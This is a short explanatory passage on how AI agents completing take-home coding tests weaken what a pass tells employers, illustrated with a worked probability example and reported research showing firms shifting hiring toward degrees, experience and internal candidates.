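Employers pay extra for a skill only if they can tell who has it, and AI agents make it harder to tell. An agent can now complete many of the coding tests that applicants take at home. Anthropic, for example, found that its models outperformed most of the people who took its performance engineering test.

Suppose 20% of applicants understand the lower layers. If 80% of them pass a test and only 20% of the others do, half of those who pass have the knowledge. Once everyone uses an agent on the test, perhaps 95% of the first group and 85% of the second pass, and only about 22% of those who pass have the knowledge. The employer then learns almost nothing from a pass and has little reason to offer someone who passes more than it would offer an average applicant, though the knowledge may be as useful on the job as before.

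Anthropic responded by writing stranger puzzles. Other employers may fall back on things an agent can't produce, such as degrees, years of work or a record inside the company. Raymond and Dillon found changes of this kind among firms that had reached their contract review. The share of newly hired experienced software engineers with a graduate degree rose by 4.7 percentage points, and the new hires had about 1.3 more years since their first degree. Hiring of experienced engineers from outside fell by about 13%, while the number of these jobs filled internally did not change detectably.

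Raymond and Dillon did not study hiring tests, and firms may have wanted more experienced people to direct the new tools. But if employers do rely more on credentials, a self-taught developer with no degree or job experience will find it harder to get paid for knowing about caches and threads.
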